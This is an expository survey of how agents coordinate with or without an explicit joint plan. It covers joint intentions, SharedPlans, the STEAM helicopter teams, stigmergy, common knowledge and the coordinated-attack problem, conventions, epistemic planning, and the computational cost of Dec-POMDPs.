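# Coordination among agents with and without a joint plan

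## What it means to coordinate with and without a joint plan

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driver, a termite, a robot or a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics and philosophy have disagreed since the 1980s about what agents need to coordinate. Some hold that a team needs an explicit joint plan worked out for the whole team, while others hold that agents who perceive the same situation and see each other act can coordinate without one.

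### Two robots and two sites

Two robots, A and B, are in a corridor with a site to inspect at each end. The job succeeds only if one robot goes to each end. A can go north and B south, or the reverse. The two options are equally good, so robot A cannot tell where to go from the sites alone. If each robot chooses by tossing a coin, both go to the same end half the time.

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does based on what it has observed. "Drive to the nearer end" is a policy, but it works only if the robots start in different halves of the corridor. A better one is "drive to the nearer end, unless the other robot is closer to it; then drive to the far end". If both robots follow this rule and can see each other, they cover both sites from almost any starting positions, though they still choose the same end if they start side by side.

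A joint policy is one such rule for every member of the team. Any two robots with a policy each therefore have a joint policy, even if nobody ever thought about the pair. What people disagree about is how the joint policy comes to be a good one. Explicit joint planning means working out the team's actions together, by a central planner or by agreement among the agents, before or while they act. A program that looks at both robots' positions, compares the two possible assignments and sends each robot to its end is a joint planner. In emergent coordination, actions come to fit together because each agent responds to what it perceives, with no plan for the team as a whole. (Psychologists draw a similar line between planned and emergent coordination in people.)

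### Plans, messages and authority

Whether a team has a joint plan, whether its members exchange messages and whether one member is in charge are three separate questions. Suppose both robots carry the same map and the same planning program, and each computes the best assignment for the pair and carries out its own half. They have a joint plan, but they exchange no messages and neither is in charge. If they follow the "unless the other robot is closer" rule instead of using the planning program, they have no joint plan, and they still have no messages or leader. If they use the planning program and radio their proposals to each other until they agree, they have a joint plan and exchange messages, but neither is in charge. If robot A instead decides when the proposals differ, they still have a joint plan and exchange messages, but now A is in charge.

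Authority can also exist without a plan. If B always gives way to A, A can wander to whichever end it likes and B will take the other.

The literature often groups together the questions of whether agents plan jointly, whether they exchange messages and whether someone is in charge. Goldman and Rosenschein's *Emergent Coordination Through the Use of Cooperative State-Changing Rules* classes air traffic control, negotiation, voting and the modelling of other agents' beliefs as explicit coordination. Yet air traffic control has somebody in charge, while voting need not, and modelling another agent's beliefs may require no messages. Current work still combines these questions. Rodriguez's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes language-model agents that improve a shared document "without coordinators, planners, or message passing".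 If such a team outperforms a managed one, we cannot tell from that result alone which of the three absences helped. In practice, agents can have some of these features without the others. Yan, Jia and Yang's *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) describes auction methods in which robots plan jointly and exchange many messages without a single supervisor, bidding for tasks and claiming them until they converge on an assignment.

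### When the plan is made

Joint planning can happen at three different times. The first is during design or training. The engineer who wrote the corridor rule considered both robots, checked what happens from different pairs of starting points, and installed the same rule in each. A training program that adjusts both robots' policies to raise a shared score does similar work without the engineer's insight. At run time, the robots just react.

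The second time is just before acting, when the robots stop at the corridor, compare positions and settle who goes where. Much of the mathematical theory of teams follows this pattern. In the standard model, the Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), a solver typically computes a joint policy in advance and each agent then follows its own part. The third time is during action, as when A finds the north door locked and radios B, and they rework the split.

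Whether teams need a joint plan depends on whether the plan in question is made during design or during operation. The corridor robots have no joint plan while they work, but their designers planned how they would coordinate. This distinction matters for understanding both sides below, because the strongest advocates of planning often attack plans fixed at design, while some of their opponents depend on careful design.

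### The case for a joint plan

The classic argument compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate through signs and rules, but nobody would call them a team, as they might the drivers in a convoy. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) asked what distinguishes the two, and Cohen and Levesque (1991) took up the same example in *Teamwork*, the version philosophers know best. Their answer is the theory of joint intentions, in which "belief" and "intention" describe states that a designer could build into a program as well as states of a human mind.

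Suppose one driver leads another until the follower knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. These intentions aren't enough to keep them coordinated. The leader may realise that they don't know where the follower lives. A rational agent drops a goal it believes impossible, so the leader speeds off, and nothing in the arrangement forbids it. Or the follower may recognise a street, need no more leading, and pull over to enjoy the scenery. Levesque and colleagues saw a worse problem, which is that the mere possibility of these events can mislead the drivers even when neither happens. The follower may take an ordinary turn as a sign that the leader has given up, and the leader may take the follower's breakdown as a sign that the follower now knows the way.

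To repair this, they began with the individual. An agent is committed to a goal *p* if it believes *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and goes on wanting this until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. The obvious extension to a team replaces belief with mutual belief, in which each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. But one member may discover privately that *p* is impossible. That member must then drop the goal at once, while under the definition the shared goal lasts until everybody mutually believes it is hopeless, so the definition contradicts itself.

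Their solution is the "weak goal". A member has *p* as a weak goal if it still wants *p*, or if it believes *p* is already achieved and wants the team to know that, or if it believes *p* is impossible and wants the team to know that. Two agents then have a joint commitment to *p*, held for some reason *q*, when:

- they mutually believe that *p* is false;
- they mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true;
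- until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true or that *q* no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has *p* as at least a weak goal.

A joint intention is a joint commitment to having done some action together, while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it.

From these definitions, Levesque and colleagues proved that each member of a jointly committed pair is also individually committed to the goal. They also proved that a member who privately learns that the goal is achieved or hopeless becomes committed to making that known. Robot A may give up on the locked north door, but it must tell B. B may not quit just because it suspects that A has quit. It keeps going until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or hopeless, because it can count on A to tell it if the work has become pointless. The proofs assume that agents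 can always reach the mutual belief they need, which real radios do not guarantee.

A joint commitment settles when a team may stop but specifies little about who does what. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) presents the mature form of the theory of SharedPlans, which describes the work in more detail. Under this theory, a group with a collaborative plan must mutually believe in a recipe, meaning a set of steps that would accomplish the task. Each member must intend that the group's action gets done and that the others succeed in their parts. Every step also needs its own plan, held by the individual or subgroup that will carry it out.

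The running example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna and they make dessert together. Kate need not know how Dan layers his lasagna, but they must not need the same pan at the same time, and both must know the details of the dessert. Each cook also intends that the other succeed. This gives Kate a reason to mention that she needs the pan at six, and to help if the lasagna goes wrong. It also addresses the problem of a cook silently dropping out, though less directly than joint intentions do. Dan tells Kate that he has finished, or can't finish, because he intends the next step to happen and sees that it can't unless she knows.

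Grosz and Kraus do not require the plan to be complete before anyone starts. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and the group may not have decided who will do some of the steps. Members fill in these gaps while cooking. The theory therefore does not require the kind of plan that critics of planning often have in mind, one finished in advance and then disrupted by events.

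In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of individuals' ordinary capacity to plan. People's plans are usually partial (someone decides to visit Boston next month and leaves the airport transfer for later), but they still shape what else those people can sensibly do. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if each intends that they both go, that this come about partly through the other's intention (which rules out forcing the other into the car trunk), that their more detailed plans mesh, and that they respond to each other along the way. Each person's intention must also be set to last if and only if the other's does, other things being equal, and all of this must be largely out in the open. Plans mesh when it is possible to carry all of them out together, according to the definition that Philosophical Issues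 in Behavioural Science's *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* quotes from his 2014 book.

On Bratman's view, someone who shares such an intention and knowingly fails to help with the luggage is irrational in the same way as someone who ignores their own plans. Whether they have also wronged their companion is a separate question, and promises are only one way to tie the two intentions together. The tie differs from the one in the older theory of joint intentions, because Bratman's conditions make each intention depend on the other persisting and include no separate duty to announce that one has stopped. That duty may be the most useful part of the older theory for a robot designer.

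Bratman claims that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, and explicitly does not claim that they are necessary. He also grants that strangers on a crowded sidewalk avoid collisions by responding to one another in complex ways, without sharing any intention to walk together, which counts as coordination as this report uses the term. His theory and the convoy example both describe something richer than coordination, so neither can show by itself that coordination requires a joint plan. They do offer an explanation of why some coordination continues when something unexpected happens.

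The test of that explanation is whether it helps to build anything. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a program developed after coordination failures among simulated helicopter pilots. The pilots flew in companies of up to eight in a military training simulator. In the first version, programmers wrote coordination plans by hand for each situation they could foresee. This worked with two or three pilots but broke down as the numbers and the missions grew. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot processed its orders before the rest and set off for the battle alone. Each patch fixed one such failure, but others kept appearing.

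STEAM replaced the special cases with about 300 general rules based on joint intentions, with a task hierarchy that parallels SharedPlans. The leader broadcasts a request to begin a team activity, every member answers, and the activity starts once all have committed. A pilot who learns that the activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant must make sure the team knows before abandoning it. Pilots also track whether teammates are filling their roles. If scouting and waiting both have to succeed, losing the only scout makes the activity unachievable. The team then replans, and another pilot or subteam takes over the scouting if one can.

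All of this could overwhelm a team with messages, so Tambe added a calculation. Let *B* be the benefit of ending an activity in good order, *τ* the probability that teammates don't already know the relevant fact, *M* the loss to the team if they don't, and *C* the loss from sending a message. Speaking is worth *B* − *C* and silence is worth *B* − *τM*, so a pilot speaks when *τM* > *C*. In clear weather, pilots don't announce a waypoint that everyone can see. They do report an enemy tank, even if the others have probably spotted it, because *M* is large.

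With this rule, a team of four completed its mission under all six sets of conditions Tambe tried. A team that always communicated also completed it, but sent ten to twenty times as many messages, and its simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six pilots. A team that communicated only when the stakes were highest got stuck on the way to the battle. Tambe reports that STEAM addressed all nine of the breakdowns he had listed from the earlier version, although for the crashed scout this meant only that the company abandoned the mission and returned home instead of waiting indefinitely. All of the general rules carried over to a second helicopter task, but only 38% carried over to simulated soccer, partly because the players could not recognise what their teammates were doing.

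This is good evidence that a general model of teamwork, applied during action, works better than a collection of plans written in advance. It is weaker evidence for joint planning itself, because every STEAM team had explicit team goals and team plans, and Tambe did not test a team that coordinated by local reaction alone.

### The case against

*Cooperation Without Communication* (1986), by Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein, is one of the earliest texts on coordinating without a joint plan, though its argument is about messages. It extends the idea of rationality from individual actions to decision procedures. In the corridor, robot A can't tell whether going north is a good action, since that depends on B. But it can work out which procedure would serve best if both robots used it, and "the robot with the lower serial number goes north" beats a coin toss. The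 robots exchange no messages, but each still has to reason about the pair, so the approach keeps something very like a joint plan.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that traditional artificial intelligence tries to build intelligence from the top down, out of thought, reason and planning, and that its conventions cannot account for large parts of what goes into intelligence. His robots consisted of layers that each connected perception directly to action. The layers competed without a central plan, and observers read a purposeful pattern into the result. Brooks called for careful engineering of the interactions between layers, so the designer did much of the coordinating in advance.

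His argument concerned what happens inside a single robot, and in the 1990s Maja Matarić extended the approach to groups. She gave mobile robots a few simple behaviours, such as wandering without collisions, following, gathering, spreading out and heading home, and combined them to produce flocking and foraging. No robot needed a plan for the group. In the corridor, spreading out would be enough, because two robots that each move away from the other end up at opposite ends, and neither has to represent the fact that there are two sites to divide. This fails if the north site needs a particular robot. According to Yan and colleagues, this line of work shows that simple rules and local sensing can produce robust group behaviour, provided the task can be expressed through local interactions.

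Termites building a nest are a clear example of coordination without a plan. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy in 1959 to describe how they do it. As Rodriguez retells it, termites deposit material infused with pheromone, the scent attracts further deposits, and a structure rises even though no termite knows the whole. In stigmergy, agents coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment, without sending each other messages. The half-built nest holds the information that a human crew would keep in a plan or pass on by talking.

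Rodriguez uses this to argue directly against joint intentions and SharedPlans. Rodriguez argues that forming mutual beliefs and tracking commitments takes a lot of effort, and more as the team grows. If every agent can read the same document and see which parts are in the worst condition, each can work on the worst part it finds without forming beliefs about what the others believe. The argument is strongest against the formal definitions, which involve an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. It is weaker against STEAM, where a pilot accepts a broadcast, or the likelihood that the others saw the same thing, as enough. Rodriguez also accepts that the method suits tasks where fixing one region rarely breaks a distant one, and that its agents keep no account of why they or their teammates act, whereas the older theories make such an account available.

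Coordination with a joint plan differs most clearly from coordination without one when an agent drops out silently. When a termite stops working, its part of the wall stays where it is, and another termite can carry on from there without being told. When the helicopter scout crashed, the company was waiting for a report that only the scout could send, and without it the company could not tell a crashed scout from one still at work. The corridor can resemble either case, depending on the task. If the sites only have to be inspected at some point, and an inspected site looks different from an uninspected one, B can finish its own end, notice that the other is still undone and go there. If both ends have to be occupied at the same moment, B cannot make up for A's absence, and unless B can see that A has gone, it will know only if A says so.

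## Theory: what agents must know in common to act together

If the two robots must occupy both ends of the corridor at the same moment, A gains little by radioing "I'm going north now" unless it can tell that B received the message. Before B commits, it needs to be able to tell that A can tell the message arrived. How many of these levels of knowledge the robots need depends on the task and on the radio.

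### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use "know" in a weak sense that applies to machines as well as people. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed, whether or not the agent has worked this out. *Ep* means that everyone in the group knows the fact *p*, *E*²*p* means that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*, and so on. The fact *p* is common knowledge if *E*ᵏ*p* holds for every *k*.

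An old puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob have been playing outside and both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because for all she knows she may be clean, in which case Bob sees no mud. Their father now says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both say no. If Alice were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she learns from his "no" that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes.

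The father announced something both children already knew, which made it common knowledge. If he had whispered it to each of them in secret, neither could have worked out the answer. Two muddy children need only two levels of "everyone knows", and *k* muddy children need *k* levels. Some tasks need infinitely many levels, which is full common knowledge.

### The coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy is. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour but may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too.

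General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. B now knows of the proposal, but A doesn't know that B knows, and so won't attack. B realizes this and sends back an acknowledgement, which also gets through. Now A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and if it didn't, A won't attack. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A can't tell whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

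A short proof shows that no other exchange of messages would help. Suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack after *k* + 1 deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the sender would attack even if it got lost. The generals always attack together, so the receiver would also attack without it. Therefore *k* deliveries would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes the messages one by one until none is left. B would then have to attack without ever having heard of the attack, so no such procedure exists.

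Halpern and Moses trace this to common knowledge. They prove that under any correct procedure, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that when messages can always fail, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so if no messages had been delivered. Therefore, under any procedure that never sends one division in alone, nobody ever attacks.

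*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that in a system whose agents have only finitely many possible states, common knowledge is equivalent to *E*ᵏ for some large finite *k*, yet the agents still cannot attain it. The generals' failure to attain common knowledge is therefore not explained by its infinite definition and their inability to hold infinitely many thoughts.

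Much of the generals' difficulty comes from having no plan in place. If they had agreed before parting to attack at dawn, and could both see the sun rise, they would need no messenger. An early joint plan can thus secure coordination that later messages over an unreliable channel can't. The theory of joint intentions requires only mutual belief, which, unlike knowledge, may be wrong. Tambe's helicopter pilots could therefore act on a broadcast without proof that it had arrived.

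### Delay, loss and weaker guarantees

Agents can fail to reach common knowledge even when every message is delivered, if they are unsure how long delivery takes. Suppose every message from A reaches B either instantly or after exactly one second, and has no timestamp. A can be sure that B has the message only one second after sending it. B can't rule out that the message came instantly, so B must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. Since the message may have taken a second to arrive, A must wait two seconds after sending it to know that B is sure of this. Each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so common knowledge never arrives, even if the one-second delay is cut to a nanosecond.

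Removing the uncertainty about delivery time does help. If every message takes exactly one second, its content is common knowledge one second after A sends it. The same holds if A and B share a clock and A writes the time on the message.

The cause is that common knowledge has to reach everyone at the same instant. If A knows that *p* is common knowledge, then B must know it too, so neither can know it before the other. But clocks drift, delivery times vary, and people take slightly different times to hear and understand a sentence. Strictly speaking, then, even the father's announcement never becomes common knowledge, yet people and computers coordinate all the time.

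Fagin and colleagues offer two ways out of this paradox. One is to measure time more coarsely. If the children answer in rounds, hearing the question a few milliseconds apart can't change what they should say, so a model can ignore the difference. The other is to require less than perfect simultaneity. Common knowledge of *p* is a state in which everyone knows both *p* and that the state holds. Each looser condition that replaces "everyone knows" gives a weaker state, which matches a weaker kind of coordination.

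| State of the group | Coordination it supports | Channel that can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | All act at the same instant | No uncertainty about timing, or dated messages and a shared clock |
| *ε*-common knowledge | All act within *ε* seconds of each other | Every message arrives within a window of *ε* seconds |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each acts when its own clock shows a set time | Known limits on delay and on the difference between clocks |
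| Eventual common knowledge | If one acts, all do so sooner or later | Every message arrives in the end |

If a messenger always arrives within *ε*, A can send "attack" and attack at once, and B can attack on receiving the message, so the two attacks are at most *ε* apart. Halpern and Moses prove that if messengers can disappear, no procedure can guarantee even that when one general attacks, the other eventually will too, unless it keeps both from ever attacking.

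Generals who accept a small risk of attacking alone can do much better than those who insist on certainty. Suppose each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost. If A sends three with the same order and attacks whether or not any arrive, A will attack alone about once in a thousand times. Most working systems accept a similar risk.

Delayed messages therefore disrupt coordination less than lost ones. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) redefines common knowledge in terms of what each agent knows at its own moment, rather than what both know at one instant: A, on sending the message, knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A, on sending it, knew, and so on. In the paper's example, the generals learn around noon whether conditions will favour an attack at sundown. Each needs an hour to prepare, and the messenger takes between one and two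 hours but never fails. The generals do not have common knowledge before sundown under the old definition, but they have it in time under the new one, and A can prepare on sending the message and B on receiving it. The two events need not be close together, as long as either both occur or neither does.

That last condition fails when messages can go missing. Gonczarowski and Moses point to the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which players can closely approximate common knowledge and still not get its benefits.

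### What shared perception supplies

People seldom exchange acknowledgements of acknowledgements, because they usually have better evidence of what they both know. Clark and Marshall's *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981) describes Ann and Bob at a table with a candle between them. Each is looking at the candle and can see the other looking at it, so Ann knows that there is a candle and that Bob knows this too. She assumes that he is as rational as she is, so she can infer that he knows that she knows. Every further level follows in the same way.

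Neither of them has to climb the levels. Adapting an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first account of common knowledge in the 1960s, Clark and Marshall say that two people mutually know *p* when some state of affairs *G* meets three conditions:

- both have reason to believe that *G* holds;
- *G* indicates to both that each has reason to believe that *G* holds;
- *G* indicates to both that *p*.

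Here *G* is the scene at the table. Once Ann has *G*, she doesn't need to confirm any level, because she could confirm whichever one she liked. This helps because, they write, people easily lose track of a statement much longer than "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows".

Publicly visible events give advocates of coordination without a joint plan a serious argument. A message reaches one agent at a time, and its sender can't be sure it arrived, whereas everyone sees a public event and can see that the others saw it too. Shared memory is a close equivalent in computing. Halpern and Moses observe that when processors share one memory and their knowledge depends on its contents, anything one of them knows is already common knowledge. The shared document that Rodriguez's agents edit comes close to this, provided they are all reading the same version.

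Common knowledge can also come from belonging to the same community. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means and expect other drivers to know it. For machines, the counterpart is whatever the designer installs in all of them before they start.

The argument from shared perception requires Ann and Bob to witness the event together, not just separately. In one of Clark and Marshall's cases, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that a cinema is showing two films. A later edition lists only one of them, and Ann marks the correction in pencil. Bob then reads that edition and sees her mark, while Ann watches him unnoticed. Both now know which film is on, and each knows that the other knows, but Bob doesn't know that Ann saw him reading. Ann can still fix this by asking him whether he has seen "the movie" showing tonight, since he can infer from the singular that she expects him to know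 about the change.

People can look at the same thing and perceive it differently. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines a misunderstanding in the operating room of a teaching hospital, where a trainee sees the same endoscopic image as the surgeon but lacks the surgeon's ability to recognise the structures in it. Robots with different sensors can also perceive the same scene differently. There is still some delay as well, since two people who meet at a café do not see each other at exactly the same instant, but this matters only if their task needs split-second timing.

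Agents with different views of a task can sometimes coordinate even if none of them perceives all of it. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) gives an example in which two agents must bring an object to a point on a plane. Agent 1 perceives only the object's horizontal position and agent 2 only its vertical position. At the start the vertical position is already right, so agent 2 sees nothing to do. Agent 1's only available push is slightly tilted, so it corrects the horizontal position but disturbs the vertical one. Agent 2 then sees the error and fixes it. However, if a requirement depends on a feature that no agent on the team perceives, the team may satisfy it by luck but can't establish that it has.

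### When several solutions are equally good

Suppose now that the corridor robots stand side by side, where each can see both sites and the other robot, and can see that the other sees all this too. They have common knowledge of the situation, but still no reason to prefer "A north, B south" to the reverse. If they are identical, run the same deterministic program and see the same things, they will choose the same site every time.

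If each robot randomly goes north with probability *p*, they separate with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at one half, when *p* is one half. No rule that treats them alike can do better in a single round. If both can see what happened and try again, still with *p* at one half, the chance that they fail in all *n* rounds is (1/2)ⁿ. They therefore have about a 97% chance of separating at least once in five rounds, and the first success takes two rounds on average. After that, they can separate every time, because both can follow the rule "go where you went when it worked".

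A visible difference between the robots can break the tie without any failures, as in the serial-number rule. But the robots must share the rule as well as the numbers. "The higher number goes north" would work as well as "the lower number goes north", so without a shared rule the robots face a tie between rules instead of a tie between ends.

A convention supplies this. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, but it works because everyone expects it. Fagin and colleagues recount Lewis's argument that a convention must be common knowledge among those who follow it. A designer can build in a convention, or agents can arrive at one through experience, as the robots do when they keep doing what first succeeded.

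People can often settle on an option without either a convention for the occasion or any experience of it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two of them had arranged nothing. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such options focal points: they stand out, and each person expects the other to notice that they do. (Researchers have since put similar choices to learning agents, in the lever game, and to language models.)

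A focal point can help identical agents make the same choice, but not different ones. If the two robots had to meet at one door, painting the north door red would give both a reason to go there. When they have to separate, the paint doesn't help, because identical robots respond to it in the same way. They need something that distinguishes one robot from the other, such as a number, a colour or a head start.

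The computer scientist Craig Boutilier brought these ideas into the mathematics of decision-making. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) describes teams that share one measure of success and move through a series of states. It assumes that no information is hidden from the agents, so their remaining problem is to coordinate on one of several equally good joint actions. Boutilier considers conventions imposed by a designer and conventions learned by the agents as solutions, and divides the problem so that agents can solve it one state at a time.

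Agents that settle ties one at a time still need a way to decide whether a particular tie is worth facing. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* adds the status of the coordination method to the description of the state, such as whether the agents have already found a split that works. Agents can then compare the long-run value of trying to coordinate with that of avoiding the problem.

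Suppose the corridor team earns 10 a day for covering both sites, nothing if both robots choose the same end, and 6 for a routine job that needs no coordination. With one day left, choosing ends by coin toss earns 5 on average, so the robots should take the routine job. With two days left, they should try the sites first. They earn 5 on average the first day and 8 the second, when they either repeat a success for 10 or switch to the routine job for 6. The total of 13 beats the 12 they would earn from two days of the routine job. A planner that ignored whether the robots had already covered both sites could not make this calculation.

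### Planning alone for the whole team

Agents can also coordinate by reasoning separately, without settling on a common plan. Epistemic planning takes account of what each agent knows and will come to know. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) studies a form of it called implicit coordination, in which each agent works out its own policy for the whole team. The policy may rely on another agent's action only if that agent will know, when the time comes to act, that the action leads to the goal. The planning agent checks this by considering the situation from the other's point of view. The agents never compare their policies, which may differ.

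A team succeeds if its agents all happen to follow the same sound policy. It can fail if their policies are incompatible, even when each policy would work if everyone adopted it. Whether the policies fit together depends on how agents choose among those that look equally workable.

Lazy agents prefer policies in which somebody else acts. If either of two lazy agents could finish the job with a single action, each adopts the policy in which the other does it, and both wait forever. Bolander and colleagues call this a deadlock.

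Naively eager agents prefer to act themselves whenever some workable policy allows it. They avoid deadlocks if their policies cover every contingency, but they can undo each other's work. In the paper's example, a chess piece is on the middle cell of a row of five, and the goal is to get it to either end. One agent can only move it left and the other can only move it right. The first moves it left, the second moves it back, and this can continue forever, even though both agents see everything and want the same result.

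Optimally eager agents choose a policy that needs the fewest further steps, and prefer their own actions only to break ties. From the middle cell, both directions take two steps. Once the first agent has moved the piece left, that end is one step away and the other is three, so the second agent leaves the piece alone. Bolander and colleagues prove that when all agents have the same information throughout, optimally eager agents with policies for every contingency always reach the goal. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that agents act one at a time, so that whoever moves first breaks the tie. Robots that set off at the same instant can't break ties this way.

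Counting steps becomes harder when the agents' information differs. Say the left-moving agent can't tell whether the piece is on the third or the fourth cell, and the right-moving agent can't tell whether it is on the second or the third. Judging by the worst case, each thinks the other's direction is shorter, so both wait. The paper solves this by counting the steps in each direction from the viewpoint of the agent who would move the piece that way. Both directions then take three steps, each agent prefers its own, and the first move determines which direction they take.

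This adjustment prevents deadlocks, but it can't prevent every loop. If one agent knows only that the left end is a target and the other knows only that the right end is, each keeps moving the piece toward the end it knows about. Each takes the only course its information supports, so neither is badly designed. Bolander and colleagues prove that for any group of two or more such agents, whatever their type, there is a solvable task on which they can fail. These agents' policies depend only on the current state and not on how it came about. An agent that considered why its partner had moved left could infer that there was a target there, and Bolander and colleagues propose this as the next step.

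Another of their examples shows how not knowing a partner's goal makes coordination harder. A round robot and a square robot must get past each other in a row of three cells, and the only place to step aside is a fourth cell below the middle one. They need five moves if both know where each has to end up, but seven if each knows only its own destination. In the second case, the square robot must step aside first so that the round one can go to the far end, the only position where it can be sure of not blocking its partner. The first robot to arrive must also show publicly that it has finished, for instance by powering down where the other can see it.

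## Theory: what a joint plan costs to compute and what is lost without one

The round robot and the square robot had difficulty only because neither knew where the other was going. In most teams, each agent also sees things that the others miss. To find the best joint policy for such a team, a planner must decide in advance what each agent should do after anything it might observe, even though the agent won't know what its teammates have observed.

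### The Dec-POMDP

The Dec-POMDP is the standard model of this problem. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by these parts:

- *n* agents that act for *h* steps, where *h* is the horizon;
- a set of states *S*, and the probability of starting in each;
- for each agent *i*, a set of actions *A*ᵢ and a set of observations *O*ᵢ;
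- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the joint action *a* (one action per agent) leads from state *s* to state *s*′;
- an observation function, the probability of each combination of observations when joint action *a* has led to state *s*′;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), which gives one number for the whole team.

At each step, every agent chooses an action. Together the actions earn a reward and change the state. Each agent then receives its own observation, but doesn't see the state, the reward, or the other agents' actions and observations. The value of a joint policy π is its expected total reward over *h* steps, *V*(π) = E[Σ *R*(*s*, *a*)]. The planner knows the whole model and looks for the joint policy with the highest value.

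A common test case has two agents in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Once anyone opens a door, the problem starts over with the tiger behind a random door. The rewards, which Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, list in full, favour acting together:

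| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Suppose the agents have two steps. They could both listen, and then each open the door on the opposite side from the sound it heard. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they hear different sides with probability 0.255. The average reward for the second step is then 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2. The reward for listening again is −2, so the best joint policy is to listen twice, for a total of −4.

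If the agents could tell each other what they heard, they would open a door when the sounds agreed and listen otherwise. They would then earn about 12.8 on the second step, for a total of 10.8. That is almost 15 more than they would earn by listening twice, which is the best plan for agents that can't compare what they heard.

### Counting joint policies

A deterministic policy names one action for each sequence of sounds the agent might have heard. With three steps, an agent acts once before hearing anything, once after one sound and once after two. There are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible sequences and three possible actions for each, so the agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. Two agents have 2,187², or about 4.8 million, joint policies.

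A fourth step adds eight sequences. Each agent then has 3¹⁵ policies, about 14 million, and the pair has about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies. A computer that evaluated a million joint policies a second would finish the three-step problem in five seconds, the four-step problem in six and a half years, and the five-step problem in about 12 quadrillion years. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the number of policies per agent as |*A*ᵢ| raised to the power (|*O*ᵢ|ʰ − 1)/(|*O*ᵢ| − 1). The count grows doubly exponentially with the horizon *h*, because *h* is an exponent inside an exponent.

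The planner can at least ignore policies that involve chance, since Oliehoek and colleagues prove that some deterministic joint policy is always among the best. The identical robots in the corridor could do no better than toss coins because they had to follow the same rule, but a planner can give them different rules and send one north.

### Why two agents are harder to plan for than one

A method cleverer than trying every joint policy might avoid most of the work, but no method can be fast in every case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* for the problem of deciding whether some joint policy earns at least a given amount on average, when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

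How hard a plan is to compute depends on how many agents there are and what they see. If a single agent always sees the state, the problem is in the class P, so a computer can solve it in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long that takes. The known exact methods take exponential time.

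With two or more agents that each see only part of the state, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. Theorists have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the time for the worst cases to grow doubly exponentially, as the number of policies above does.

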